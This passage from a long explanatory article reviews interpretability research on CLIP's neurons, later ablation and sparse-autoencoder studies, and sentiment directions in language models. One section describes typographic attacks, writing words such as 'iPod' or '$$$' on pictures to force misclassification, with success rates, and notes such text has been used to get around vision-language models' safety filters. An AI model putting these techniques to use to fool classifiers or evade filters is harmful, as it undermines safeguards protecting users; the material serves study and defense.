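Here *g*(*x*) is the list of activations in an earlier layer, and *f* is the rest of the calculation up to the neuron, so *f*(*g*(*x*)) is the neuron's activation. The weights *w* come from a linear probe that separates pictures of the theme from ordinary pictures. The gradient ∇*f* measures how much each earlier activation raises the neuron's activation. The second term is therefore large when the picture contains features that fit the theme and raise the neuron's activation.

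This method suits neurons that respond to a subject in many forms, because researchers can run one search for faces that activate the neuron and another for words. They direct the first search toward faces, so a face in the result is weak evidence that the neuron prefers faces, but it does show what kind of face activates the neuron.

### The Donald Trump neuron at different strengths

The article has much better evidence for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Goh and colleagues divided the neuron's range of activations into equal intervals and collected about 650 pictures from across them. A labeller sorted the pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. This sample includes weak and negative responses, so it avoids the main weakness of looking only at the pictures that activate a neuron most.

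The researchers measured activations in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the pictures above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, a category that covers photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, his slogans, and "Make America Great Again" hats. The activations have much longer tails than a bell curve, in which a value above 30 standard deviations would practically never occur.

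The 90% figure is precision, and Goh and colleagues warn that their plots don't show recall. Recall, or hit rate, could still be low, as with the top 60 pictures of the lamp neuron. Weaker activations are far more common than strong ones, so most pictures related to Trump may be in the weaker range. The plot would not show this, because the researchers sampled the same number of pictures from every interval.

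Goh and colleagues also checked in the other direction. They searched Google for photographs of eleven people "giving a speech at a microphone" and measured the Trump neuron's response to each person. The setting is the same for everyone, so podiums and microphones can't explain the differences. The neuron responded most to Trump and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The response roughly matched the researchers' own sense of how closely each person is associated with Trump.

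The most negative values came from pictures of the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists, rainbow flags and musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem. The labelled set contained only four pictures related to black and gay rights, so the researchers collected 20 more through Google without looking at their activations first. These reliably produced negative values, mostly three to six standard deviations below zero.

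These values were taken before the step that turns negative activations into zero, so the next layer receives the same 0 from this neuron for a rainbow flag as for any other picture with a negative value. The pattern still shows how the neuron's weights combine its inputs.

Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They think a person is more likely to have a neuron if they appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions, though chance also plays a part. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron.

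### A neuron that changes meaning with its activation

Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures in the same way for what they call the East Africa neuron, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names, maps, and the names of phone companies and television networks. Its medium activations came mostly from photographs of people of African descent.

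This neuron appears to encode a region when judged only by its top pictures, but its medium activations, which are far more common, appear to be responses to ethnicity. Which description fits better depends on the choice of activation threshold.

The researchers suggest that nearly every picture of people gives weak evidence about a region, while flags are rarer but give strong evidence. If so, the two kinds of response serve the same purpose, and the neuron isn't polysemantic in the way the cat-and-car neuron is. Even so, a system that relies on this neuron to identify a region will usually be reacting to people's appearance.

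### How many neurons have a clear meaning?

CLIP's famous neurons are selected examples. To estimate how typical they are, Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer:

| Judgement | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 38 | 76% |
| Polysemantic, but with interpretable parts | 9 | 18% |
| Not yet interpretable | 3 | 6% |

They give a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the first share. In a layer of 2,560 neurons, that would be about 1,640 to 2,250 interpretable neurons. The interval accounts only for the chance involved in sampling neurons, not for the possibility that other people would have judged the same neurons differently.

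In the BERT study described earlier, two annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions. A similar count for random directions in CLIP would have shown how much of the 76% came from people's readiness to see patterns. Goh and colleagues say that in their experience single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, but they didn't report such a count.

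An "interpretable" neuron can respond to more than one thing. Goh and colleagues write that a Barack Obama neuron also responds, more weakly, to Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron to pictures of breakfast. They would count such a neuron as interpretable because its responses are related.

It is often unclear whether a neuron should count as standing for a region of the world. The researchers found 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5%, whose five most activating words were all geographic. This count misses neurons such as one for Canada that responds to "hockey". Including such neurons raised the share to about 4% on a conservative definition and as much as 8% on a generous one.

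One polysemantic neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. Another responds to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined". They suggest that the concepts overlap superficially in one form, such as spelling, and that the neuron then responds to each concept in its other forms too. Such a neuron might be left over from early in training, before CLIP could distinguish the words, or it might be an efficient way to store several features at once, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. The researchers hadn't ruled out coincidence, since any two concepts have many features that might happen to overlap.

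The Spider-Man neuron raises a similar problem. A garden spider and a man in a red and blue suit look very different and are connected mainly by a word and an emblem. Most people would consider that link meaningful, but not the one between Philadelphia and Philip. CLIP may have learned both links in the same way, though, and the activations alone don't show where the boundaries between concepts lie.

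### People and places without a neuron

The vast majority of people CLIP recognises don't have their own neuron. Goh and colleagues say it represents them with combinations of neurons, which are often related to the person. The Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Mike Pence. They found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but found one for the television show *Friends* that responds to her.

Results in the CLIP paper suggest how much these combinations can do. When Radford and colleagues gave RN50x4 photographs of celebrities and 1,000 names to choose from, it picked the right name 38.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

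OpenAI said in its announcement of the findings that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and can sometimes identify the neighbourhood. But the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and the information didn't split neatly into neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP stores the information as a direction or in some more complicated form.

CLIP may rely on several neurons to represent a place, even one that has its own neuron. Goh and colleagues found that the neuron for the United States generally doesn't respond when a more specific one, such as the neuron for the West Coast, does. This resembles the absorption problem in sparse autoencoders. If tested on all pictures of the United States, the general neuron would miss many of them, although CLIP as a whole recognises them.

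### Classifying pictures with three neurons per category

To test what the neurons are useful for, Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear probe to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The probe used an average of three neurons per category, or about 3,000 weights in total, while a full probe on 2,560 neurons would have 2.56 million. Its five best guesses included the right category for 56.4% of the pictures, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

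This is a low score for an image classifier. In the CLIP paper, an ordinary probe on the same version of the image encoder got 78.2% with its first guess alone, which is a stricter test. The sparse probe's first guess is right at most 56.4% of the time, at least 21.8 points lower. But three neurons per category would be useless if every category were spread thinly over the whole layer.

The probe identifies a category by combining broad neurons, so it doesn't show that each category has its own neurons. One bird neuron helped it identify bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and jays, and one dog neuron helped it identify huskies and cocker spaniels. Goh and colleagues were surprised that the neurons roughly follow the hierarchy of WordNet, the database of words from which ImageNet takes its categories, even though CLIP's training didn't include this hierarchy. Radford and colleagues had included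 WordNet's terms in their search queries, which may have helped CLIP learn the categories, but the queries contained no information about how the terms are nested.

This probe, like the one that exposed the sentiment neuron, shows what can be read from the layer. Its neurons were chosen using labelled ImageNet pictures, and CLIP may weight them differently when it matches pictures to captions. The probe also doesn't show whether other neurons hold the same information.

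### Following neurons to the caption

CLIP's own use of the neurons depends on how they affect the match with a caption. If we ignore where things are in the picture, the score is approximately

$$\text{score}\approx\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

where *x*_img is the list of neuron activations, *x*_text is the text encoder's output and *W* is a table of weights. For a fixed caption, *W x*_text gives each neuron one weight, so a caption works much like a probe that CLIP builds itself. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is somewhat extreme.

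The researchers searched for the neurons that support captions such as "I am feeling jealous". CLIP has far fewer emotion neurons than English has words for emotions, and the researchers found that it combines these neurons. Jealousy was success plus grumpiness, and boredom was relaxation plus grumpiness. Some combinations reflect stereotypes or accidents of the data. The combination for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture, and the one for "embarrassed" included a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012. The published combinations are tidier than the raw search results, because a second procedure selected the most distinctive neurons and the researchers removed some text-related ones by hand.

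To test each combination, Goh and colleagues then gave CLIP a blank picture, raised the activation of the most important neuron and confirmed that the score for the emotion word rose. This clamping experiment, like the one on the sentiment neuron, shows that the neurons can influence how CLIP scores captions. However, only one step separates these neurons from the output, so the test mainly confirms that the approximation gives the top neuron's weight the right sign. They didn't delete any of the neurons to measure how much worse CLIP would do without them.

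### Writing "iPod" on a meerkat

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on something else might fool the model. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. In one example, they wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Handwritten notes stuck to real objects, such as an apple, could also fool it.

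To measure how often this works, they added words to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted an attack as successful if the target category became the most likely one. Before the attacks, 74.2% of the pictures were classified correctly. These are results for classifiers that use a linear probe on RN50x4:

| Written on the picture | Target category | How they found the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
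| "trash" | Waste container | By examining neurons | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | By trying category names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | By examining neurons | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | By examining neurons | 36.4% |

The words changed only about 7% to 8% of the pixels. Most words may work less well than these, since the researchers were looking for effective attacks.

The meerkat example shows that written words can outweigh the rest of a picture, but not which neurons are responsible. Goh and colleagues found the iPod attack by trying category names, without first finding an iPod neuron, and any route through the model from the written word to the category would produce the same result.

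The attacks found by examining neurons are more informative. Neuron 1330, for finance, responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", which suggested that adding "$$$" might make CLIP classify pictures as piggy banks. It did so in about a third of the pictures. A linear probe doesn't use the text encoder, so the attack can't work by matching the written symbols to the category's name. The dollar signs must activate some of the same features that the probe uses to recognise piggy banks.

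Neuron 1330 is probably one of those features, but the dollar signs change the activations of many neurons at once. The researchers changed the picture and did not set the neuron's activation directly, although OpenAI's description of the attack as "forcing the finance neuron to fire" makes it sound like a clamping experiment. To isolate the neuron's role, they would have had to hold it at its normal value while adding the dollar signs, and check whether the attack still worked.

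Typographic attacks still work on models made after 2021. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 image-and-text models in which such attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. According to *Dyslexify* (2025), researchers have also used written words to get around such models' safety filters.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, traced the cause in transformer versions of CLIP to particular attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the picture. When they shifted these heads' attention away from the picture's patches, accuracy under attack improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 1%. This is good evidence that those versions rely on a limited set of components to read, but these are whole heads in a different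 kind of network, so the result can't confirm the role of neuron 1330.

### The announcement and the press

Goh and colleagues wrote that their neurons might sound like grandmother neurons, but differed from what many neuroscientists mean by that term because they also responded to associated things. They also avoided the term "concept neurons" because they thought it might encourage people to read too much into the neurons. They preferred to think of each neuron as a visual version of a topic, like those that language models learn from words that occur together.

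In its announcement, OpenAI repeated several of the limits, including the missing San Francisco neuron, but emphasized the similarity to the brain more. It said that the Spider-Man neuron bears a "remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron. But it also noted that the Halle Berry neuron doesn't respond to other names, while the Spider-Man neuron responds to pictures of spiders as well as to the character.

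Kahn (2021) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you* that individual neurons "can encode a particular concept" and compared them to grandmother neurons. Later in the article, he reported that many neurons respond to several kinds of thing and that San Francisco has no neuron of its own. He also wrote that the Halle Berry neuron responded when the patient heard her name, but in the 2005 experiment the patient saw it written on a screen.

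The title of The Decoder's article *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* overstates the research. Goh and colleagues had allowed that earlier models might have contained similar neurons that nobody had noticed. The article does mention that the idea of a grandmother neuron is now considered outdated.

OpenAI and the press also drew attention to neurons that suggest prejudice, such as neuron 1257, which responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. In a separate test, Radford and colleagues had CLIP choose between labels for people, animals and criminals. It put about 14% of photographs of Black people into non-human categories, compared with less than 8% for every other group. Neuron 1257 is a possible cause, but nobody in these studies tested whether the errors depend on it.

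Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) quotes Goh as saying that the brain and synthetic vision systems seem to be converging on a similar way of organising information. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Axios that the similarity supported the idea that deep learning could go further than people think. CLIP's training on captions offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the similarity, because it rewards the model for giving a photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him and a picture of his name similar representations when their captions are similar. Goh and colleagues wrote that such abstract features might be the natural result of aligning pictures with text.

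## Later tests of CLIP's neurons

Goh and colleagues raised the activations of single neurons in CLIP but didn't delete any, so they didn't show how much the model relies on them. Other researchers have since removed neurons and larger components from CLIP and related models. They worked mostly on newer versions of CLIP built as transformers, while the Spider-Man and Trump neurons belong to a convolutional network. None of them deleted either neuron.

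### How a neuron in a transformer affects the output

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) mainly studies ViT-B-32, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a 12-layer transformer. The encoder cuts a picture into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch, plus one for the "class token", which gathers information about the whole picture. Each layer adds to these lists in two steps. Attention heads first copy information between lists, and neurons then process each list separately. After the last layer, a table of weights turns the class token's list into the one that CLIP compares with captions.

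A neuron in a middle layer can influence the output by several routes. Gandelsman and colleagues distinguish three effects:

- The direct effect is what the neuron itself adds to the class token's list, ignoring anything that later layers do in response.
- The indirect effect is the total change in the output when someone replaces the neuron's activation with its average and lets the later layers run as usual.
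- The second-order effect is the part that passes through the attention heads of later layers and from there straight to the output.

In CLIP the direct effect is almost the same for every picture, so it reveals little about what a neuron does. The indirect effect is hard to interpret because later layers can make up for a missing neuron. The researchers therefore concentrated on the second-order effect. For one neuron in layer *l* and a picture *I*, it is

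$$\phi(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h}\;\sum_{i}\big(p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,w\big)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the neuron's activation at list *i* (one of the patches or the class token), and *a*ᵢ is the share of attention that head *h* in the later layer *l*′ gives to that list when it updates the class token. Their product is a single number that depends on the picture. The second bracket combines the neuron's output weights *w*, the head's weights *W* and the final table *P* into a list of numbers that is the same for every picture. The formula multiplies this list by the single number and adds up the results over all later layers, heads and lists.

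Suppose a neuron has the activation 2 on one patch of a picture and 0 everywhere else. One later head gives that patch 30% of its attention and has the fixed list (1, −1). Another gives it 5% and has the fixed list (0, 2). The second-order effect is 2 × 0.3 × (1, −1) + 2 × 0.05 × (0, 2) = (0.6, −0.4). If the two shares of attention are swapped in another picture, the effect is (0.1, 1.1). The formula therefore allows the same neuron to push the output in very different directions for different pictures.

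The second-order effect of most neurons came close to having a single direction. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's effect with one fixed direction, multiplied by a number that depends on the picture, and added the average effect. The model's accuracy on ImageNet barely fell. This matters for naming neurons, because a neuron that pushed the output in a different direction for every picture could hardly have a stable meaning.

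### Removing the effects of a whole layer

The largest second-order effects came from layers 8 to 10. To measure them, the researchers replaced the effects of every neuron in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 pictures, then tested how well CLIP could sort ImageNet's pictures into 1,000 categories using captions alone. For layer 9, they compared this with replacing the activations themselves:

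| Effect replaced with its average, for every neuron in layer 9 | ImageNet accuracy afterwards | Share of the effect's variation along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Both accuracy figures come from altering a whole layer of roughly 3,000 neurons at once, so neither shows the effect of removing a single neuron. Removing one would presumably lower accuracy far less, since Gandelsman and colleagues write that many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept.

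Removing one route does more damage than removing all of them. The researchers attribute this to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for what was removed, as McGrath and colleagues described in language models in 2023. Self-repair can't happen when the researchers remove the second-order effects, because they subtract these from the output and leave everything else as it was in the intact model.

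The gap could also arise without any backup. Suppose a neuron adds 5 points to the score for "cat" through the attention heads, and a later layer always subtracts 3 points in response. Deleting the neuron removes both effects and lowers the score by 2. Subtracting only the contribution through the attention heads lowers it by 5, because the later layer's 3-point reduction remains. The second-order figure measures how much one route contributes to the intact model, while the indirect figure measures how well the model performs without the layer. I think the indirect figure is the better guide to how much CLIP relies on these neurons.

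The second-order effects were also sparse. When the researchers replaced a neuron's effect with its average for all pictures except those where it was largest, accuracy changed little. Replacing it for only the 100 pictures where it was largest reduced accuracy considerably. They concluded that each neuron's effect is significant for less than 2% of pictures.

That is selective, but a neuron could still matter for many concepts. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories makes up 0.1% of the test pictures, so a neuron that mattered for 2% of the pictures could matter for every picture in 20 categories.

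The same general pattern appeared in ViT-L-14, a larger transformer version of CLIP, though more layers contributed and removing the second-order effects of any one layer did less damage.

### Several meanings for one neuron

Because CLIP puts pictures and captions in the same space, researchers can describe a direction in its output with words. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each neuron's direction *r* as a weighted sum of the text encoder's lists *t* for different words:

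$$r\approx \gamma_1t_1+\gamma_2t_2+\dots+\gamma_mt_m$$

A search algorithm chose the *m* words and their weights from the 30,000 most common words in English. The researchers repeated this with about 28,000 descriptions of pictures that ChatGPT had written. These are some of the results for layer 9:

| Neuron | Words with the largest weights | Descriptions with the largest weights |
|---|---|---|
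| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes, a person in extreme weather |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | a lime garnish, sweets in glass containers |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a Bullmastiff's neck folds |

Neuron 4 seems to have one broad theme, winter. Neuron 2914 is harder to sum up, because its words cover vehicles and a type of cloud, and its descriptions also include clothing and a dog. The researchers conclude that single neurons often correspond to several unrelated concepts.

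The word lists alone are weak evidence for this. The model approached its original accuracy only when the algorithm used 128 texts per neuron, and a list that long will contain unrelated items for almost any direction. Applying the method to random directions would show how much of the mixture comes from the method. But the pictures with the largest second-order effects also support the conclusion. For neuron 2914, they include both cars and boats.

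The researchers then tested whether such mixtures affect what the model does. For a pair of categories, such as dogs and deer, they took the 100 neurons most relevant to telling the two apart and collected other words associated with these neurons. They used a language model and an image generator to make pictures of one category that also contained the things those words describe. Then they checked by hand that each picture showed the intended animal or vehicle and not the other one in the pair.

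Across five pairs of categories, CLIP misclassified between about 5% and 23% of these pictures. When the researchers chose 100 neurons at random, it misclassified about 1% at most. The unrelated meanings therefore influence CLIP's decisions, but usually not enough to change the answer. Each test used 100 neurons together, so it can't show how much any one of them contributed.

Gandelsman and colleagues also used groups of neurons to separate objects from their backgrounds. For each object, they averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched the category name. They labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method that used direct effects. They needed no labelled outlines, so the neurons they picked by name do tend to respond where the object is. But because they averaged 200 neurons, the result shows little about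 how well one of them would do.

### What this means for the Spider-Man neuron

These results don't apply directly to the neurons reported in 2021. Gandelsman's team studied neurons in the middle of a transformer, several layers before the output. The Spider-Man neuron is in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, with only the final pooling step between it and the output.

This position would make a deletion easier to interpret because no later layer of neurons could compensate for the missing one, although some of the other 2,559 neurons in its layer might hold the same information. Researchers could replace the neuron's activation with its value on an unrelated picture and measure how often CLIP still chooses the right caption for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the printed word "spider". They would also need to repeat the test with changes of the same size in random directions.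 Without such an experiment, the neuron's weights and responses are the only evidence that CLIP uses it.

The analysis of second-order effects is also incomplete for transformers. A neuron can change where later heads attend and how strongly later neurons activate. The second-order formula omits the first effect because it uses the attention shares from the intact model, and the second because it counts only the route through the heads.

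### Picture neurons in a text-only language model

CLIP's image and text encoders learn together from captioned pictures. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) asked whether neurons can connect pictures to words without such joint training. They studied a captioning system built from BEIT, an image encoder trained on pictures without text, and GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. Other researchers had joined the two with a single table of weights, which they trained on captioned pictures while keeping both models fixed.

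For each picture, Schwettmann and colleagues estimated how much every neuron in GPT-J contributed to the first noun in the caption. If *Z* is the neuron's value before its activation function and *y* is the score of the noun, the estimate is

$$g=Z\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial Z}$$

The value *g* approximates how far the noun's score, *y*, would fall if *Z* were zero. For example, if *Z* is 2 and a small increase in *Z* raises *y* by half as much, *g* is 1. The researchers could calculate *g* for all the neurons in one pass, which is much faster than deleting each one.

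They also read each neuron's output weights as a list of the words it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 makes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" more likely, and pictures of horses activate it. About half of the highest-scoring neurons had lists of mostly recognisable English words. On an automated measure of how well text fits a picture, these lists averaged 23.4, close to the 23.6 for the system's own captions. Lists paired with the wrong pictures scored 21.7.

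The words nearest to the inputs that GPT-J receives from the table of weights matched the pictures no better than chance, so the researchers concluded that the translation into words happens inside GPT-J. The inputs must still contain information about the picture, since GPT-J has no other source for its captions, but apparently not in a form that resembles individual words.

The deletion experiment used all the validation pictures from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Removing up to 6,400 of the neurons with the highest estimates lowered the probability of the caption's noun by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The content of the captions also changed, and the researchers report that altering these neurons can remove a concept from a caption.

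GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 neurons each, so 6,400 is about 1.4% of them. The effect on a given noun is concentrated in a small part of the network, but still involves thousands of neurons. The researchers also chose the neurons separately for each picture, using their estimated effect on the same noun whose probability they then measured, so it would be surprising if deleting them had done nothing. Choosing neurons on one set of horse pictures and deleting them while the model captions another set would be a better test of whether they represent horses.

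The word "multimodal" means something different here than in the 2021 article. The Spider-Man neuron receives all its input, including printed words, as pictures. The horse neuron responds to a picture and makes related words more likely in a caption. Presumably, GPT-J learned to group words about horses from text alone, and the table of weights was then trained to activate that group with pictures. If so, a neuron can link pictures and words even though its own weights were never trained on pictures.

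### Comparing CLIP's units with sparse autoencoders

Since many of CLIP's neurons have several meanings, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on its activations to separate them. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a way to compare the two. Their score measures how alike the pictures are that activate a unit. If *a*ₙ is the unit's activation for picture *n*, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and *s*ₙₘ is the similarity of pictures *n* and *m* according to a separate image model, the score is the weighted average

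$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

(The paper prints the number of pairs as the divisor, but an entry that is silent for most pictures could then never score close to 1, as many of theirs do. The published scores must come from dividing by the total weight.)

Pach and colleagues applied the score to a large transformer version of CLIP, at four layers and at the final output. They report the best unit in each case:

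| Units | Highest score at each of the five places |
|---|---|
| CLIP's own | 0.01 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder, same number of units | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder, same number of units | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Either type, 64 times as many units | 1.00 |

BatchTopK and Matryoshka are two designs for sparse autoencoders. The last row is the least informative because a larger autoencoder has more entries to choose the best from, and an entry that responds to only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. In the fairer comparison, between equal numbers of units, about 90% of the Matryoshka autoencoder's entries at the final output scored higher than CLIP's own units.

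People mostly agreed with the score. The researchers showed 71 participants pairs of picture sets and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Each set held the 16 pictures that most activated one unit. The majority choice matched the score for 79.0% of the 1,000 pairs. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores were nearly equal and 93.5% when they were far apart. This validates the score as a measure of how alike a unit's top pictures are, but not of how the unit responds to everything else.

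The score of 0.01 for CLIP's own units may exaggerate how mixed they are. For example, a unit might have the value 3 for ten cats, −3 for ten cars and 0 for 980 other pictures, so that a threshold of 1.5 separates the cats from everything else. But rescaling turns 3, 0 and −3 into 1, 0.5 and 0, so the 980 other pictures dominate the average. If any two cats have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, the unit scores only 0.0003. An autoencoder entry that is 1 for the cats and 0 for everything else scores 0.9, although it is no better at detecting cats. The score is therefore biased towards units that are usually 0, which the autoencoders are trained to produce.

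CLIP's "own units" in this study are the individual numbers in the class token's list or in the final output, not neurons of the kind in the 2021 article. As with the 768 numbers from BERT, there is little reason to expect a concept to correspond to any one of them. An autoencoder trained on the Spider-Man neuron's layer would give a more relevant comparison.

The autoencoders also lose information. With about 20 active entries per picture, one of them reproduced 66.8% of the variation in CLIP's activations. With a single active entry, the units scored higher overall, but the share of variation reproduced fell to 31.3%. In language models, partly random autoencoders have done almost as well as normal ones on other tests, so the same control would be useful for CLIP.

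Pach and colleagues also clamped individual entries while LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, processed CLIP's activations. When they gave LLaVA a blank white picture, asked for a love poem and raised the entry for pencils, the poem's subject changed to pencils. Lowering the entry for knives made LLaVA leave the knives out of its description of a photograph, though it still mentioned the strawberries next to them.

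They clamped 1,000 entries, one at a time, and asked LLaVA to describe a white picture in one word. They then measured how similar each answer was to the pictures that most activate the clamped entry. The similarity averaged 0.259 with clamping and 0.212 without it, compared with 0.283 between a photograph and its correct category name and 0.185 between a photograph and a random name. Clamping raised the average from about 28% to about 76% of the way from the random-name score to the correct-name score. This is good evidence that many entries can influence LLaVA's answers. However, the researchers set every entry to 100, whatever its normal range, so the test doesn't show how much the entries usually influence the answers.

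### The attention heads that read words

Written words can override the rest of a picture, as when the word "iPod" made CLIP misclassify a meerkat. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues traced how information about the words reaches the output in five transformer versions of CLIP. They printed a wrong category name on each picture from 100 ImageNet categories and trained linear probes on the class token's activations after every layer. Probes for the object improved gradually from layer to layer. Probes for the printed word had low accuracy in the first half of the model, which then rose sharply to more than 99% by the end.

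The improvements came from the attention steps, while the neurons' steps tended to make both probes less accurate. The researchers therefore looked for attention heads that attend to text. They added words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to that area. A few heads, all in the second half of the smallest model, scored more than two standard deviations above the average.

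They then removed heads in order of this score by setting what each one adds to the class token to zero. They kept a removal only if it improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with misleading words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | from 74.4% to 75.0% | from 46.9% to 66.8% |
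| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | from 79.8% to 79.5% | from 51.9% to 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | from 83.7% to 83.4% | from 54.1% to 75.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | from 83.2% to 82.6% | from 46.7% to 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | from 85.1% to 84.7% | from 61.9% to 78.6% |

In ViT-B, the misleading words lowered accuracy by 27.4 points before the eight heads were removed and by 8.2 points afterward, so those heads accounted for about 70% of the loss. Although the researchers had chosen the heads using printed words, accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on photographs of objects with handwritten notes stuck to them.

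The heads also matter for ordinary reading. Given pictures of words and a short list of possible answers, ViT-B chose correctly 55.5% of the time with the heads and 25.0% without them. It kept most of its ability to recognise objects, so reading and object recognition depend partly on different components.

Hufe and colleagues also adjusted the heads without deleting them, which gave stronger evidence than the deletions alone. Misleading words had less effect when they reduced the attention these heads gave to the picture's patches, and more effect when they increased it.

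One head in ViT-B comes close to being a text detector. Its total attention to the patches separates pictures with added words from the originals, with an area under the curve of 0.887. Some of its apparent false alarms were correct, because the original pictures contained watermarks or copyright notices. But a head is much larger than a neuron and outputs a list of numbers, so even a head that specialised in text wouldn't be a single unit for a concept.

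Without using category labels, Liu and colleagues found heads that respond to printed text. They trained a sparse network related to an autoencoder, with separate entries for each head, and checked how similar the pictures that activated each entry looked. For some heads, the pictures looked alike, as with an entry for Siamese cats. For others, the pictures shared little except similar printed words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". A second measure, based on how much the patches containing text contributed to an entry, tended to pick out the same heads in the later layers.

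Liu and colleagues suppressed attention heads they had chosen by picture similarity, which worked especially well on one set of photographs with handwritten notes. Average accuracy over five models rose from 45.6% to 82.4%. When they applied the method from *Dyslexify* instead, it was 63.7%. On three other sets, the two methods differed by less than five percentage points.

These experiments show how words get into the class token, but not where a word and an object activate the same neuron. The finance neuron reported in 2021 could have a counterpart in these models that combines the reading heads' output with information about the object. Researchers could test this by removing the reading heads and checking which neurons stop responding to printed words but still respond to the objects those words name.

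## Neurons, directions and learned features in recent language models

The sentiment neuron appeared in several separately trained networks, but all of them were LSTMs trained on Amazon reviews. Most language models are now transformers, which have no gates to carry one unit's value forward through a text. As in BERT, each layer adds its output to a list of numbers kept for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers call this list the residual stream, and its individual entries have no special status.

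A transformer's neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a separate part of each layer. Each neuron computes its activation from the residual stream, multiplies its fixed output weights by that activation, and adds the result to the stream. A transformer could therefore represent sentiment as a direction in the stream, as a single neuron, or across many neurons.

### A direction for sentiment

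Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, searched the residual streams of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Pythia, a family of openly available models. They wrote short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and had the model complete a conclusion. They then recorded the stream at the adjective and looked for a sentiment direction in three ways:

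- K-means clustering splits the recordings into two groups without using labels. The direction runs from the centre of one group to the centre of the other.
- Logistic regression is an ordinary linear probe trained on labelled reviews.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until swapping the values along it between positive and negative reviews changes the model's answers as much as possible.

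K-means needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023 preprint) reports that, in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the three directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.87 with one another and at most 0.02 with a random direction. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) Each direction was spread over many entries of the residual stream, whereas the 2017 sentiment neuron was a single unit.

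To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues ran it on one review but gave the stream the value that a review of the opposite sentiment has along the direction. They left everything else in the stream unchanged. This table shows how often the swap reversed the answer of Pythia 1.4B, using the best layer for each direction:

| Direction | Template reviews | Phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
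|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

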